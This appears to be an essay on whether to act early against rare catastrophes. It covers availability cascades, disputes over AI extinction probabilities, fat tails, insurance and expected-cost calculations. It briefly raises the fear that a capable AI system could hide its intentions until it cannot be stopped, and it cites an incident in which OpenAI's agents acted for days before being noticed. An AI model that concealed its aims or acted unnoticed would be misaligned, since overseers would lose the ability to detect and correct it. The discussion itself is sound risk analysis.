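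False alarms also do harm. In 1976 a new swine flu killed a soldier in New Jersey, and the US government vaccinated about 45 million people against a pandemic that never came. The vaccine caused Guillain-Barré syndrome, which can lead to paralysis, in roughly one in 100,000 of them. The judge Richard Posner, who wrote one of the books Wiener reviewed, worries that false alarms also make the public stop listening. Jared Diamond, who wrote the other, replies that a warning system that never gave a false alarm would miss some real dangers.

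### Fears that spread because people repeat them

A fear can spread widely without much evidence behind it. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) describes a process that begins when somebody voices a worry, often after a striking event. Some people who know little about the subject take the worry as evidence and repeat it (an informational cascade). Others repeat it because they want approval or are afraid of looking callous (a reputational cascade). The more often people hear about the danger, the more easily it comes to mind, and the more likely it seems because of the availability heuristic. Activists, companies and officials who understand this process can start it deliberately.

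*When Fear Feels Like Fact* describes how, after a televised cardiac arrest, news reports and social media make sudden cardiac death among young athletes seem common. Families and doctors then press for extra heart tests, more to relieve their own uncertainty than to make anyone safer.

Cascades mislead anyone who only counts worried people, because the count doesn't show how many of them found evidence independently. Suppose the odds that a danger is real start out even, and each independent piece of evidence doubles them. If ten people each found such evidence independently, the combined odds are 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1. If one person found it and nine copied her, the odds are still only 2 to 1.

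It is fair to worry that concern about existential risk spreads by imitation, since many of the people who discuss it know one another and read the same books. But that is a reason to check what evidence each of them has, not to assume that there is none. Kuran and Sunstein accept that campaigns that spread concern in this way often do good by drawing attention to neglected problems. Complacency can also spread by imitation, as it did among the students who stayed in a room filling with smoke because nobody else had moved. Sunstein and Zeckhauser argue in *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* that the availability heuristic leads people to take too many precautions when examples come to mind and too few when none do.

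### Are the probabilities good enough for policy?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a careful case against acting on forecasts of extinction by AI. They accept that concrete evidence might come too late. But they argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification that reasonable people couldn't simply reject, and that nobody can provide one for these forecasts.

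They consider three ways to justify a probability. A forecaster can count similar past events, as car insurers do, but nothing in the past is similar enough to extinction by AI. A forecaster can also calculate from a reliable theory. This works for asteroids, because astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones. Physicists can also use data from nuclear tests to work out how much dust would darken the sky. No comparable theory exists for AI. The third way is to use personal judgement, but the forecasters in the 2022 tournament disagreed widely. A quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction by AI at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it at practically zero.

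Narayanan and Kapoor also think that a good track record can't show whose judgement to trust. They imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, but one never gives a forecast below 1%, so she exaggerates any risk smaller than that. If the two answer different questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts for the more accurate one to have a 95% chance of coming out ahead under a common scoring rule.

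This exaggerates the difficulty. If both forecasters answer the *same* questions, their scores differ only on the tiny risks, and roughly 100,000 questions are enough to tell them apart. About 1,000 will do if every question concerns an event with less than a 1% chance. Somebody who gives 1% to events whose real chance is one in a million would be found out even sooner. If she were right, then by the rule of three there would be only a 5% chance that none of the events happened in 300 such questions. But the questions would have to be about things like next month's earthquakes, and Narayanan and Kapoor are right that skill at those may not carry over to extinction.

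Narayanan and Kapoor's critics have had mixed success. The podcast Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024) accuses them of misunderstanding how Bayesians use probability, but they say they don't object in principle to giving unique events a probability. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by an employee of the forecasting site Metaculus, argues that numbers make it possible to see who has predicted AI progress accurately, but Narayanan and Kapoor agree that forecasts of progress can be useful. A reader of their essay made a better objection, that uncertainty is a problem for both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor claim that restricting AI development would probably *increase* existential risk, which is also a forecast about an unprecedented event.

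Concern for freedom can also justify restrictions. Drug companies have to show that a medicine is reasonably safe before they sell it, and few people consider this illiberal, because those who would bear the risk have rights too. A government that permits a technology has also made a decision about its risk, even if it never estimates that risk numerically.

Not knowing the probability of a catastrophe can even be a reason for more caution. The economist Weitzman showed that when people know little about a catastrophe, the probability distribution they should use tends to have a "fat tail", which means extreme outcomes are much more likely than under a bell curve. For example, suppose some quantity follows a bell curve. If we know its average and spread exactly, the chance of a value five standard deviations above the average is about one in 3.5 million. If we have to estimate both from only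 five measurements, the chance is about one in 200. This reasoning applies well to the climate, where scientists have some measurements but too few, and less well to AI, where researchers haven't agreed on what to measure.

### When the first mistake is the last

Bostrom's argument for acting early doesn't depend on any particular probability. Because existential risks leave no room for trial and error, he concludes that people must try to foresee new threats and be willing to pay for prevention before anything has gone wrong.

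The danger is greatest when people take a risk repeatedly. Insurers and mathematicians call a loss "ruin" when it makes recovery impossible, and *From a false sense of safety to resilience under uncertainty* argues that people overlook ruin because they consider each small risk separately, as a smoker might consider a single cigarette. A gamble that triples your money half the time and otherwise takes all of it increases your money by 50% per round on average. But if you stake everything ten times in a row, you have a 1 in 1,024 chance of having anything left.

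Bostrom argues that we can't learn from an existential catastrophe, but his argument leaves room for learning from smaller mistakes. Engineers found the year-2000 fault by setting clocks forward, without waiting for a bank to fail. Whether it is reasonable to wait for more evidence therefore depends largely on whether we can observe the danger on a small scale first.

Wiener (2016) builds on this idea in *The tragedy of the uncommons*. In a "tragedy of the commons", people who share a resource such as a fishery each have a reason to take too much, and together they destroy it. Societies can often overcome this by learning from experience. As catches shrink and prices rise, people agree on limits. A tragedy of the uncommons involves a rare catastrophe, which people can't learn to manage by living through it. Wiener argues that this inability to learn, rather than uncertainty, is the best reason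 to take precautions.

Uncertainty about a risk is easy to confuse with being unable to learn about it by trial and error. The effects of a new pesticide may be very uncertain, but a government can allow it in one district and watch what happens. The risk of a large asteroid impact is fairly well known, but nobody can improve asteroid defences by trial and error with real impacts. A rule based on uncertainty would require more caution about the pesticide, while Wiener's version of the precautionary principle requires more about the asteroid. Dupuy objects that the precautionary principle treats every danger as a gap in scientific knowledge, but this objection doesn't apply to Wiener's version.

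Farber (2012), in *Uncertainty*, still applies the precautionary principle in response to uncertainty, but tries to make it less crude. Where nobody can supply probabilities, his "α-precautionary principle" uses a weighted average of the best and worst cases, with a weight α on the worst. Suppose we would lose 1 by banning a technology, but could gain 10 at best or lose 100 at worst by allowing it. Allowing it then scores 10(1 − α) − 100α, which is worse than the ban's −1 whenever α is more than 0.1. Farber thinks his principle calls for great caution about climate change and less about nanotechnology. But someone has to choose α, and people who disagree about a probability will probably disagree about α as well.

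### Why people neglect rare catastrophes

Wiener names three causes of neglect: unavailability, mass numbing and underdeterrence. Unavailability is the reverse side of the availability heuristic, in which people neglect a risk because they can't easily recall an example of it. Smaller disasters don't necessarily make people take larger ones seriously, because people may treat the worst disaster they have known as an upper limit. Yudkowsky suspects this happens, and the flood-plain residents Kates studied seemed to do it. Mass numbing is the psychic numbing that Slovic describes.

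The law doesn't do enough to deter companies from risking a catastrophe. The threat of a lawsuit normally gives them a reason to be careful, but as *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk* points out, nobody can sue after human extinction. Even a much smaller catastrophe could bankrupt the company responsible. Suppose a company worth $200 billion runs a 1% risk of causing $20 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $200 billion, but the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $2 billion. From a purely financial point of view, it shouldn't spend more than $2 billion on removing the risk, though society would gain from spending up to $200 billion.

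Compulsory insurance could close part of this gap. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) calls the wish to wait until AI has caused losses "understandable but mistaken", and argues that insurers can start charging for catastrophic risk at any time. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers who had been covering terrorism without charging for it stopped, and the US government had to share the risk before they would cover it again. But insurers need a probability to set a price, so Narayanan and Kapoor's problem applies here too, and no insurer could pay for an extinction.

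Wiener also claims that experts worry more than the public about rare catastrophes, the reverse of the usual pattern for familiar dangers. The survey evidence for this is mixed. The public's median estimate for extinction this century was about the same as the experts' when researchers asked for a percentage, but far lower when they asked for odds.

### Acting now or waiting: an illustration

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows when waiting makes sense. Acting now costs *c* and removes the danger. If we wait, there is a probability *p* that the danger is real. In that case, there is a probability *w* that we get a warning in time, and then we pay *c* and are safe. Otherwise we suffer the loss, *L*. The expected cost of waiting is

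*p* × [*wc* + (1 − *w*)*L*]

and we should wait if this is less than *c*. Suppose the catastrophe would be 10,000 times as costly as prevention, so *L* = 10,000*c*.

| Chance of a timely warning (*w*) | Cost of waiting if *p* = 1% | Cost of waiting if *p* = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100*c* | 1*c* |
| 90% | about 10*c* | about 0.1*c* |
| 99% | about 1*c* | about 0.01*c* |
| 99.9% | about 0.11*c* | about 0.001*c* |

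With a 1% chance of catastrophe and a 90% chance of a warning, the expected loss from waiting is ten times that from acting. Waiting is better only if the chance of a warning is above about 99%. A person can therefore think a catastrophe is very unlikely, expect a warning, and still have good reason to act now.

The calculation also shows when unreliable probabilities matter. At *w* = 90%, acting is worthwhile for any *p* above about 0.1%. The tournament's superforecasters gave extinction by AI a 0.38% chance and the experts gave it 3%, so with these invented costs both groups should act, and their disagreement doesn't affect the decision. At *w* = 99.5%, the threshold rises to about 2%, and only the experts should act. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that the true figure may be far below 0.38%, which is possible.

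People can also pay to make a timely warning more likely. Raising *w* to 99.9% is better than acting at once if it costs less than 0.89*c*. NASA took roughly this approach when it catalogued large asteroids. Nobody needs to build a spacecraft to deflect every possible asteroid if telescopes can find a dangerous one decades ahead.

With AI, people disagree about *w* as much as about *p*. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, because organisations adopt new technology slowly. They recommend policies that reduce uncertainty and make society more resilient. This approach makes sense if warnings will come in time. Others fear that a capable system might hide its intentions until people could no longer stop it. The Hugging Face incident gives some support to both sides. It was a warning well short of a catastrophe, but OpenAI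 took several days to notice what its agents were doing.

### What the calculation leaves out

A warning is no use if nobody acts on it, and the record of past warning events is not encouraging. If a timely warning is 99% likely but governments act on only half of such warnings, *w* is about 50%, and the expected loss from waiting is about 50*c* when *p* is 1%.

Acting early may also fail. With *p* at 1% and no prospect of a warning, the expected loss is 100*c*, so a measure that removes less than a hundredth of the danger costs more than it saves. The cost of prevention may fall as people learn more, or rise sharply once they depend on a dangerous technology, as happened with nuclear weapons.

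Precautions carry risks of their own. After the attacks of 11 September, many Americans drove instead of flying, and *When Dread Risks Are More Dreadful than Continuous Risks* notes that fatal road crashes increased. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that this caused about 1,600 extra deaths in the following year. In his 2005 review, Wiener pointed out that trying to deflect an asteroid might break it into many pieces more likely to hit the Earth. Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro warned in 1994 that anyone able to push asteroids away could also push one towards us.

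Let *q* be the chance that a precaution itself causes an equally bad catastrophe. Acting now then costs *c* + *qL*. In the example where waiting costs 10*c*, waiting is better once *q* exceeds 0.09%, or about one in 1,100. The people who propose a precaution will probably find a probability this small as hard to estimate as the original danger.

Some precautions are easy to undo. *The new normal*, a study of attitudes to COVID-19 restrictions, argues that extreme caution was defensible in early 2020, when nobody could measure the danger, but not after better information arrived. This suggests acting early with measures that, unlike a war, can be relaxed later, and committing in advance to review them.

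The size of *L* is also disputed. Posner valued human extinction at $600 trillion, or $50,000 for each of 12 billion people, half of them not yet born. He deliberately chose a low figure to show that precautions would be worthwhile even then. Wiener notes that at $7 million per life, the figure American regulators used, the six billion people then alive would be worth $42 quadrillion, 70 times as much. If the loss is infinite, as some believe, any probability above zero justifies any expense, and the calculation gives no basis for choosing between one imagined catastrophe and another. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal hell is reason enough to believe in God.

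Very small probabilities can matter even when the stakes are finite. Physicists once put an upper limit of 2 in 100 million on the risk that an American particle collider would destroy the Earth. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* observes that most people accept a personal risk of that size, which is about the same as a typical American's yearly risk of dying in a shark attack. But across six billion people, it comes to 120 expected deaths. If an experiment certain to kill 120 people would be unacceptable, the limit was too high to show that the collider was safe.

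### Does believing in extinction make people impatient?

Even if acting early is wise, persuading people that extinction is likely could make them less willing to do it. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, reach this conclusion with an economic model. People who might die before next year have a reason to enjoy things now. Let *m* be a person's yearly chance of dying from ordinary causes, and *M* the yearly chance of human extinction. A selfish person values a benefit next year at

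(1 − *M*)(1 − *m*)

of the same benefit today. Somebody who cares equally about descendants doesn't mind *m*, as long as births replace deaths, because the family will still be there to enjoy the benefit. But extinction would kill the descendants too, so the factor becomes 1 − *M*. If such a person believes that *M* is 0.1%, a benefit fifty years away keeps 95% of its value. If they come to believe that *M* is 1%, it keeps only 61%. Growiec and Prettner infer that the greater people think the danger is, the less they will invest in preventing it.

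Some evidence supports the first half of this argument. In 1990 the economist Joel Slemrod reported that people saved less in countries where more of them expected a world war. But saving for old age is different from preventing a war, and the model doesn't include prevention, since it treats *M* as a fixed number that nobody can change. Growiec and Prettner allow one exception, when people believe that a particular measure would reduce the risk. This exception is very large, because people would hardly pay for a preventive measure they didn't believe in.

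We can add prevention to the model. Let each year of humanity's existence be worth 1. If the risk is *M* every year forever, the future is worth 1/*M* in total, or 1,000 when *M* is 0.1% and 100 when it is 1%. Now suppose a measure cuts the risk by a tenth.

| What the measure does | Gain if the risk is 0.1% | Gain if the risk is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts a permanent yearly risk for ever | 111 | 11 |
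| Cuts a permanent yearly risk for one year | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Cuts a risk that lasts only one year, before a safe future worth 1,000 | 0.1 | 1 |

The paradox appears in the top row, where a higher risk makes prevention less valuable because humanity will probably die of the remaining risk before long. In the middle row, the size of the risk doesn't affect the value of prevention, and in the bottom row, a higher risk makes prevention more valuable. The result depends on whether the danger is permanent or temporary. Someone who thinks AI will be dangerous only until researchers learn to control it should want to spend more on prevention as their estimate of the risk rises, while someone who expects one deadly invention after another might reasonably give up.

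Impatience also matters little when the danger is close. Even at an extinction risk of 1% a year, a benefit ten years away keeps about 90% of its value. Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports prevention, so the case for it doesn't depend on the distant future. A reduction of 0.1 percentage points in the chance that all 340 million Americans die would save 340,000 lives on average. At $7 million per life, that is worth about $2.4 trillion, not counting people not yet born.
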